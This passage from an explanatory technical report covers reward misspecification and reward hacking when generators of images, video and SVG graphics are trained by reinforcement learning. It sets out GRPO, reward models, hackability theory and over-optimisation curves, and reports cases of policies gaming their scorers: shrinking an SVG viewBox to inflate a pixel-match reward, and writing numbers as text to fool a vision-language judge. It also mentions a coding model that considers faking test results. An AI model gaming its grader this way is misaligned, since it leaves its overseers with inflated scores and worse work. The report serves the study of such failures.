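# Reward misspecification and vague criteria in reinforcement learning for generated images, video and graphics

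## How image generators are trained on rewards

An image generator is a model that turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Developers usually train one in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns from a large collection of captioned images to produce pictures like them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes new pictures, an automatic scorer gives each a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring pictures more likely. Developers now use the same approach for video generators and for language models that write code for a drawing or a web page, which a separate program turns into a picture.

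The second stage exists because resemblance to the training images is rarely the goal. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses file size as a simple example. Captions rarely mention file size, so a prompt cannot request a small file, but a score computed from the compressed image can train a model to produce one.

Most of what people want from a picture is harder to measure than its file size. In this report, the intended goal is what the designers or users want, whether or not anything measures it. Developers have to optimise a stand-in for that goal, called a proxy reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward signal in this kind of training as "at best a proxy objective". The policy is the generator being trained, and the base model is the same generator before reinforcement learning,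 which developers keep as a frozen copy for comparison. A rollout is one output that the policy produces during training for the scorer to rate.

### From one score to many small choices

Reinforcement learning trains agents that act in steps and collect rewards, so applying it to image generation requires defining the steps. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it to produce an image. Black and colleagues treated each denoising step as an action. At step $t$, the policy receives the prompt $c$ and a partly denoised image $x_t$, and its action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The reward is $r(x_0, c)$ for the finished image $x_0$ and zero at every earlier step.

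They had a technical reason for cutting the process up. Nobody can compute exactly how likely a diffusion model is to produce a given finished image. A single denoising step, however, is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, and its probability density is easy to evaluate. Training can therefore adjust the steps one by one. In its simplest form the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\Big],$$

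where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. Every step on the way to a picture gets multiplied by that picture's score, whether or not the step contributed anything. The method also needs nothing from the scorer except the number. Any feature of the finished picture that raises the number will tend to become more common, including features the designers never thought about.

Many current image and video generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the model learns a velocity that carries noise towards an image. Sampling from a flow model is ordinarily deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same image, but reinforcement learning needs to try variations and compare them. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the deterministic equation with a stochastic one, which adds fresh noise at each step but leaves the overall distribution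 of images unchanged at every point in the process. They also found that their model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, could learn from rough images made in 10 denoising steps instead of its usual 40.

Autoregressive image models fit the framework more directly. They build an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, and each token is an entry in a learned codebook of image fragments. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AR-GRPO*, used a codebook of 16,384 entries and treated the choice of the next token as the action. They scored only complete sequences, after a decoder had turned them into images, because a score for a single token would usually be meaningless. In *X-Omni* (2025), the decoder is itself a diffusion model, which the developers hold fixed while they train the token model. The survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*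 (2025) describes DanceGRPO, which applies the same training scheme to text-to-image, text-to-video and image-to-video generation.

Generating graphics code adds a rendering stage between the policy and the score. Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) is a text format that describes a drawing as shapes, paths and colours. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write SVG code token by token, rendered the code into pixels and scored the result. Gradients cannot pass from the pixels back through the sampled tokens, which rules out ordinary supervised training on the picture's appearance, but reinforcement learning does not need that gradient. In one experiment the policy was Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, which learned to draw from captions without receiving any images. Its only feedback on how its drawings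 looked was a score from a second model. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) lists other SVG systems, including SVGen and Reason-SVG, that use reinforcement learning with scores for whether the code renders or how well the picture matches the request.

### GRPO and the KL penalty

A raw score is hard to learn from, because some prompts are easier than others. A score of 0.6 may be excellent for a crowded street scene and poor for a single apple. Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate what score to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic, which, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, is typically as large as the policy itself. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

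$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four pictures of a red bicycle score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the last picture's steps more likely and the first picture's steps less likely.

Now suppose the scores are 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72. The advantages come out exactly the same. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences, so a hundredth of a point of noise in the scorer can push the policy as hard as a real gap in quality. Rodriguez and colleagues subtracted the group mean and left out the division, which keeps the size of the gap. The opposite problem appears when every rollout gets the same score, as happens when a yes-or-no judge accepts all of them. The numerator is then zero and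 the group teaches the policy nothing. (The standard deviation is zero too. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the formula defined.)

The full objective contains two brakes. Write $\rho_i$ for the probability of rollout $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

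$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

For diffusion and flow models, the same expression applies at each denoising step. Clipping limits each update because making a good rollout more likely brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a factor of $1+\epsilon$. Yuan and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, and Rodriguez and colleagues set it to 0.4.

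Clipping does not prevent slow drift over thousands of updates, so the last term, the KL penalty, is there to limit it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the base model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues derive that, in a flow model, the divergence is the squared distance between the velocities predicted by the policy and the base model, multiplied by a factor that depends on the step. This distance does not measure how the picture looks, so the term penalizes a change that improves pictures as much as an equally large one that spoils them. The penalty can therefore limit how far a policy follows a bad reward, but it cannot correct the reward.

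### Kinds of reward, from vague to explicit

Scorers differ in how precise their criteria are. A vague criterion, for example "good quality", doesn't specify which visible properties matter. An explicit criterion specifies a visible property and a way to tell whether the picture has it.

Aesthetic predictors are among the vaguer rewards. Black and colleagues used the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale from 1 to 10. Its input is the image's embedding from CLIP, a network that maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space, with matching pairs close together. The predictor never receives the prompt, so it doesn't penalise an attractive image for showing the wrong thing. The highest-rated images in its training data were mostly artworks, which suggests that it favours images that look like art.

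Preference models do take the prompt into account. Their makers show people two images for one prompt, record which they choose, and train a network to give the chosen image the higher score. The usual assumption behind this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write as

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

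Here $x_w$ is the image people preferred and $x_l$ is the one they rejected. Two images with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an image that scores one point higher has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a preference model's score has no natural zero and no level that means "good enough".

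The three most common preference models are PickScore, HPS (Human Preference Score) and ImageReward. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) trained PickScore on choices collected through a web app, where people typed their own prompts, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The training set held 583,747 such choices from 4,375 users. HPSv2 was trained on 798,000 choices over 433,760 image pairs, according to *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025). PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, while *ImageReward* (2023) starts from BLIP, another vision-language network.

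These models predict human choices fairly well. PickScore matched users' choices 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for human annotators and 56.8 percent for random guessing (which exceeds 50 because ties earn partial credit). Kirstain and colleagues point out that the annotators were at a disadvantage because they did not know what the user had in mind. But the data record only which image won, not whether it followed the prompt better, had nicer light, or had fewer mangled hands. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that when PickScore and CLIP disagreed, PickScore often picked the prettier image, which was sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

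Su and colleagues tested how well these scorers recognize what a picture contains. They paired each image with one correct and one incorrect caption, so the image's beauty could not affect the choice. Random guessing would score 50 percent. On WhatsUp, which tests where objects are, PickScore scored 50.6 percent, HPSv2 50.0 and ImageReward 52.0. On one of two counting tests, the three scored between 52.8 and 56.2 percent. They did much better on the other counting test and on captions with an inserted or replaced object. But if a reward can't distinguish left from right, training on it does little to improve where a generator places objects.

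Text-image similarity narrows the criterion to the match between picture and prompt. The CLIP score measures this match as the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's vector. However, it doesn't specify which properties have to match, and it does poorly on the same tests, scoring 48.9 percent on WhatsUp.

A vision-language judge, a more capable scorer, reads both image and text and answers questions about them. The simplest way to use one is to ask for a single verdict. Su and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B "Is this a good image of" followed by the prompt, and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward. This scored 97.0 percent on WhatsUp. HPSv3, a preference model fine-tuned from the same judge, scored 85.9 percent, and it did 16.6 points worse than the judge on a test of captions that arrange the same things differently. But its agreement with human preferences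 was higher, at 66.8 percent compared with 56.6. The vaguely worded question was therefore better for checking what an image shows but worse for predicting which images people prefer, and neither scorer covers the intended goal. Black and colleagues had earlier asked a judge what is happening in the image, then rewarded the similarity between its description and the prompt.

A rubric replaces a single verdict with a list of explicit criteria. Each criterion is judged separately, and the answers are combined into a reward, for example as a weighted sum. For images, *FRABench and UFEval* (2025) has separate criteria for the number of objects, their colour and their other attributes. Its example for colour is that a prompt for "a blue car" should produce a car that is blue. Designers can use one list for all requests or write a rubric for each prompt. For a blue car outside a bakery, the rubric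 might ask whether there is a car, whether it is blue and whether the building behind it is a bakery. The answers usually still come from a judge and can be wrong.

At the explicit end are checkable rewards, which a fixed procedure computes. *GenEval* (2023) runs an object detector and a colour classifier on the picture to verify what a prompt such as "a photo of four cats" demands. Liu and colleagues turned this benchmark into a training reward. For counting they used

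$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

so three detected cats where the prompt asked for four earn 0.75. For written text they applied optical character recognition (OCR) and set $r = \max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\, 0)$, where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits between the text in the image and the requested text, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the requested text's length. A sign that reads OPFN instead of OPEN also gets 0.75.

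These formulas give exact measurements, but only of specific properties. GenEval can count the people in a picture but not the fingers on their hands, and its detector, trained mainly on photographs, does not work well on art in an unusual style. Developers often combine several kinds of reward. Yuan and colleagues added together a CLIP score, HPSv2, the score from an image-quality network and a judge's assessment of realism, with equal weight. In such a sum, a gain on one part can offset a loss on another.

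### Where vagueness can enter

"Vague" can describe the user's prompt, the criterion, or the question put to the judge, and more often than one might expect, only some of these are vague.

Kirstain and colleagues describe users as people with an idea that may be incomplete, who write a prompt that may lack details. Someone who types "a poster for a jazz night" has specified neither the colours nor the style. The prompt is under-specified, but that is fine because many different posters would please this user. The designers set the criterion, which may be just "a good poster" or may require every word on the poster to be legible and correctly spelled. The wording they give the judge may or may not express that criterion.

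Rodriguez and colleagues wrote two such questions for their SVG training. The easy one is whether the drawing resembles the description. The hard one is whether the image matches it "clearly, accurately, and aesthetically pleasing". The hard question adds criteria, but it still allows only one yes or no for all of them and does not define a clear match. To evaluate the finished model, they gave a larger judge two scales from 0 to 5 with a description of every level. For instance, a 3 for alignment means that the main objects are right but notable details differ. These scales are much more explicit than the training questions, though the upper levels of the aesthetic scale still depend on phrases like "harmonious colors".

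A detailed prompt does not make the reward explicit. If a user asks for four red cubes to the left of a green sphere, PickScore still returns one overall number. Conversely, the text-rendering prompts of Liu and colleagues specify the words on a sign but not its material, setting or lighting, yet the OCR reward is exact. A designer who cares about the number of cats can lose that criterion by asking the judge whether this is "a good image of four cats", because the judge may then pass an attractive picture with five. Explicit criteria are harder to write for under-specified prompts. Somebody has to guess which properties the user would have cared about, and a wrong guess is another way for the reward to depart from the intended goal.

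### Misspecification, hacking and reward-seeking

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the intended goal, and it exists before training starts. Reward hacking happens during training, when the proxy reward rises while the results get worse when judged by the intended goal.

The standard illustration is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say the aim is to finish fast and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used those points as the reward, assuming they would reflect progress in the race. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The reward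 was misspecified from the outset, but the hacking began only when the boat found the lagoon during training. With different target positions or a weaker learner, the same reward might have produced a good racer.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition of reward hacking to images. Under this definition, optimising an imperfect proxy makes performance worse on the true objective. Rodriguez and colleagues also use the term when the score rises but quality does not improve. Under either definition, a bad image alone is not enough to establish reward hacking. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* treats hacking as a property of the model, the reward it trained on and the true reward taken together, so nobody can diagnose it without knowing the training reward. For example, a garish image is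 not evidence of reward hacking if the model never trained on a score for colourfulness.

Nobody can compute the true reward for a picture, so researchers ask people or use held-out measures, which are quality measures that are not part of the reward. Liu and colleagues, for example, tracked four other automatic scores to detect hacking. Those scores are also proxies, and two scores that miss the same flaws can rise together while the pictures get worse.

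*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as a model representing its grader and conditioning its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper stresses that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the boat as an example of hacking without seeking, since it had no concept of a reward. A coding model seeks reward without hacking if it considers faking a test result but does the work properly because it expects a grader to catch the fake.

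A diffusion model is probably much closer to the boat than to the coding model. Language models that write graphics code are less clear-cut. Rodriguez and colleagues trained one that writes out a plan before it draws, so it could reason about how its drawings are scored. The drawings could get worse as the score rises whether or not it does.

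## Theory: when a higher score stops meaning a better picture

A misspecified reward doesn't always do harm. A sharpness score leaves out most of what people want from a picture, but training on it may still improve pictures for a while. The theory covers which proxy rewards could ever make pictures worse, and how far training can optimize one before quality falls.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

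$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the score but makes the results worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that no change of policy that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because even if the robot neglects the kitchen to clean one more rewarded room, the owner is no worse off. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

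The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, it earns 0.5 on average under both the proxy and the owner's reward. If it cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward. The coin flip therefore scores higher on the proxy but is worse for the owner. The same problem can arise with image generators, because they sample their outputs at random.

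The main theorem generalises this. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning a region with room for small changes in every direction, then any two unhackable rewards either rank all the policies in the same order or include one that gives every policy the same value. No useful simplification of the true reward is therefore safe. This is because a policy's average reward is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Unless the proxy and the true reward rise fastest in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because those also contain an open set.

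For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues showed that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. An autoregressive image model with a fixed codebook and a fixed image length can meet these assumptions, but a diffusion model does not, because its partly denoised images vary continuously. A real network also has far fewer parameters than there are possible pictures, so the set of policies it can represent contains no open set of policies. For such sets, the theorem's conclusion may or may not hold.

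A larger limitation is that a hackable reward may never be hacked in training. The definition counts any misranked pair of policies, including policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that hackability doesn't determine whether the trained policy does well or badly. Almost any practical reward for pictures, whether PickScore or a cat counter, is probably hackable in this sense, so comparing rewards requires a model of what happens during training.

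### A worked example: colour without anatomy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, supply such a model. A person cares about several attributes, the reward covers only some of them, and a limited resource forces trade-offs. Their illustration is a content recommender with four attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100. The same budget works for a picture with two attributes, colour $c$ and anatomy $a$:

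$$c^2 + a^2 \le 100, \qquad \text{quality} = c + a, \qquad \text{reward} = c.$$

The budget stands for the generator's limited capacity. Say the base model starts at colour 3 and anatomy 8, which leaves some capacity unused.

| Point in training | Colour (the reward) | Anatomy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Spare capacity runs out | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Quality peaks | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
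| Further training | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Further training | 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| Highest possible reward | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Colour can rise to 6 without any loss of anatomy. After that, each small increase in colour lowers anatomy by $c/a$ times as much. This ratio starts at 0.75, so quality still improves. It reaches 1 at colour 7.07, where quality peaks, and further increases in reward lower quality. The last one-point increase in colour reduces anatomy to zero, and the final pictures are worse than the base model's. The reward rises steadily from 3 to 10 throughout, with no sign of where quality peaks.

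The position of the peak depends on what people value. If they cared twice as much about anatomy as about colour, quality would start to fall as soon as the spare capacity ran out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a proxy reward that leaves out some of the attributes a person values. They prove that if optimisation of this reward converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimiser could still trade some of it for more reward. Under further conditions, the person's loss has no limit.

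The result holds only if the attributes share a limited resource. If good colour and good hands used separate parts of the network, colour could reach its maximum without making hands worse. How much they overlap in a real generator has to be measured.

### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a rise and fall of this kind in language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

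They measured how far a policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of its divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for reinforcement learning and one for best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

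The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative to zero:

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the peak distance grows exponentially with $\alpha/\beta$, so the result is very sensitive to the quality of the proxy. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at a distance of about 20 and a height of 5. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak to a distance of about 10 and lowers its height to 3.1. At $e \approx 2.7$ times the peak distance, the policy's gold score has fallen back to its initial value.

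Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it halted the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

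They also separate two ways a proxy can fail. In the first, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. Some of the optimisation then goes into selecting lucky noise, and the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy. If both are normally distributed, a gain of one point on the proxy brings an expected true gain of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

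which is never negative. This kind of noise wastes effort but can't make the curve turn down. They attribute the downturn mainly to the second failure, in which the policy reaches outputs unlike those the proxy learned from and the proxy's rules of thumb no longer hold. For instance, a proxy that learned from moderately colourful pictures that colour is good may give its highest scores to garish ones.

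Later work, also on text, has extended the analysis of this curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the true reward lost by aligning to a proxy and uses this loss to explain the curve's shape.

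Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the prediction fitted the results well. They selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, and no humans supplied preferences.

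*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reviews results in which quality improves throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, so the rise and fall is not universal. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives every output the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so optimising it does no harm.

The evidence is thinner for image models. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on the CLIP score alone. After 200 steps, CLIP had risen 3.4 percent and HPS was almost unchanged. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3 percent and HPS was down 2.8 percent. The two scores diverged as expected, but HPS is itself a proxy, and four checkpoints are too few to establish a curve. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from text models cannot be used to predict how many steps an image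 model can safely take.

### Small differences that count as large ones

As the bicycle example showed, dividing by the group's standard deviation in GRPO makes tiny gaps in score count as much as large ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". Four pictures scoring 0.270, 0.271, 0.272 and 0.273 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, just as they would with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The closer the scores are, the more the division magnifies the gaps between them.

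They argue that this causes reward hacking. When they trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but from around step 160 the pictures became badly oversaturated. Training on UnifiedReward, another learned scorer, made the pictures unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores are more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and training on it failed sooner, which is consistent with their argument.

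But noise alone can't fully explain a steady drift towards darkness. Random errors would raise the score of a dark picture in one group and a bright one in the next, so they would largely cancel out over many groups. The scorer must also consistently give dark pictures higher scores, even if only slightly higher. Dividing by a small standard deviation then amplifies that bias.

Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A judge compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is its win rate, the share of the other pictures it beats:

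$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x^i \succ x^j).$$

The judge is UnifiedReward-Think. One control run instead used win rates computed from the ordinary UnifiedReward scores, which tests the new formula without the new judge. The main test, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts with one to five yes-or-no checks each. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers the checks, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 83 percent of a sample.

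| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |

Training with the pairwise judge gave the best results on every measure. Its largest gains over training on the UnifiedReward score were in rendering text (from 34.4 to 47.1) and logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1). Randomly flipping 10 percent of the judge's verdicts lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.9. With groups of eight, the comparisons raised the time to compute rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

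Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the wider spread of win rates, which run from 0 to 1. But their formula still divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the wider spread. Four pictures in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are again ±1.34 and ±0.45. Win rates do remove the extra weight that outliers receive. If the last of the four close scores were 0.300, its ordinary advantage would be 1.73, but its win-rate advantage would stay at 1.34.

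Based on the control run, the change of formula accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench over the UnifiedReward score, and the change of judge accounts for the rest. The researchers still consider the formula the key to stability, because in their sample pictures it greatly reduced the dark drift even with the old scores. Both can be true, since UniGenBench mostly measures whether a picture follows the prompt, and darkness would barely affect its scores. Held-out measures can also be misleading. In the HPSv2 run, PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor all rose while the pictures became oversaturated.

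### Does spelling out the criteria help?

Win rates change how training uses a judgement, but they don't make the criterion any less vague. Two arguments lead to different expectations about the effect of making the criterion explicit.

According to the compression argument, the problem comes from using a single score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a function that compresses many features of an output into one number. Very different outputs can then receive the same score. For example, a picture with superb colour and bad hands may score the same as one in which both are decent. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whichever high-scoring outputs are easiest to produce, and these tend to have surface features, such as high contrast, that were correlated with approval in the training data. The survey also describes a third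 force. The policy and its evaluator adapt to each other over repeated rounds and may end up with the same blind spots. If compression is the root cause, designers should judge each criterion separately.

One objection is that compression need not lose anything important, because, as Wahi points out, a single number can preserve the whole ranking that a task needs. In the colour example, the true quality is one number, $c + a$, and the problem comes only from leaving out $a$. A rubric must also produce a single number, because GRPO needs one reward per picture, so it can help only by improving what goes into the sum.

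The omission argument starts from the fact that every list of criteria is finite. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) borrows the argument from economics, where Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that agents with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. The paper concludes that reward hacking is a "structural inevitability" whenever the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the goal. On this view, adding a criterion to the list protects that criterion but moves the damage to something else.

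Adding lighting to the toy model as a third attribute shows how much this matters. The budget stays at 100, and the base model starts with 5 points in each attribute, for a quality of 15.

| Attributes in the reward | Quality when spare capacity runs out | Quality at the highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 17.1 | 10.0 |
| Colour and anatomy | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Colour, anatomy and lighting | 17.3 | 17.3 |

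Listing more attributes in the reward always gives better pictures after full optimisation, which favours explicit criteria. But with two of the three attributes listed, full optimisation still leaves the pictures worse than the base model's, because lighting falls to zero. If training stops early, the choice of list hardly matters, so a short experiment could find little difference between two rewards whose results would differ widely after more training.

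Both arguments imply that listed properties will improve, so a rising rubric score can't distinguish between them, and the evidence has to come from unlisted properties. If compression is the main problem, replacing an overall score with explicit criteria, while keeping the same judge and amount of training, should improve people's overall ratings and leave unlisted properties no worse. If omission is the main problem, unlisted properties should get worse as the rubric score rises, and adding an item to the rubric should shift the decline to other properties. The arguments also differ on rubrics written for each prompt. More precise criteria should help if compression is the main problem, but a list about the bakery and the blue car may leave out general faults, such as warped wheels, that a standard checklist would catch.

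Neither argument covers a judge that gets a listed item wrong. Wahi counts such misjudgements as proxy error, along with omissions. Unlike omissions, they would show up as a rising score for an item in which people looking at the pictures see no improvement. Adding more items would not fix that and would give the judge more chances to be wrong.

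## Case reports: exploits found in single training runs

Developers who train image generators sometimes report exploits they found during training, often in a few paragraphs of an appendix. They usually describe the reward, what the policy produced and how they fixed the problem. The exploits have different causes, and a clearer criterion would have prevented only some of them. Sometimes the scoring software had a fault, sometimes a judge misread the picture, and sometimes nobody had scored the quality that got worse.

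### Faults in the measuring apparatus

The simplest case comes from the SVG training of Rodriguez and colleagues. In one of their tasks, the policy receives an image and writes SVG code that reproduces it. Part of the reward compares the rendered drawing with the original pixel by pixel, after rescaling both to zero mean and unit variance:

$$R_{\text{img}} = \operatorname{clip}\Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\,\big\| I_{\text{in}} - I_{\text{pred}} \big\|^2,\ -1,\ 1\Big).$$

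A policy was trained to reproduce images as SVG files, with a reward of 1 for a perfect copy. The training software set the rendering resolution from the viewBox in the policy's own file, which is the rectangle of coordinates that the drawing occupies, then resized the original image to match. The policy learned to declare a viewBox one unit wide and one unit high. Both images shrank until there was hardly anything left to compare, and the reward went up. In the extreme case of a single pixel, a portrait and a plain square could match, and subtracting the mean would remove even the pixel's brightness. The fix was to render every drawing at the size and aspect ratio of the original image.

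The mistake was to let the policy choose the resolution at which the images were compared. Rewording the criterion would not have prevented the exploit, because "Reproduce this image pixel by pixel" is already about as explicit as a visual criterion gets. A longer list of things to compare would have had the same flaw if the comparison still used the shrunken images.

*CogEvol* (2026), a report from CogEvol Inc. and Tsinghua University on models that write slides and interactive web pages for teaching, describes a bug in the reward for slides. A vision-language judge's score for content made up 60 percent of the reward. The other 40 percent came from a program that checked explicit layout criteria, such as whether elements collided or tables overflowed. The program normalised coordinates in the wrong order, which left its score too weak to constrain the layout. At the worst point in training,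 the content score had risen by 0.46, the layout score had fallen by 0.31, and 45 percent of slides had severely broken layouts. After the developers fixed the bug, both scores rose together.

The same team also found a fault in its evaluation software, which had been sending the model a template instead of the user's topic. This made a gain of 4.8 points look like 11.6.

### Judges that misread

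In 2023, Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on prompts of the form "n animals". The reward was the similarity between the prompt and a description of the picture by the vision-language model LLaVA, with no separate count of the animals. The policy learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Researchers call this a typographic attack, in which writing inside a picture changes a vision model's output. The spelling didn't matter as long as the letters moved LLaVA's description towards "six".

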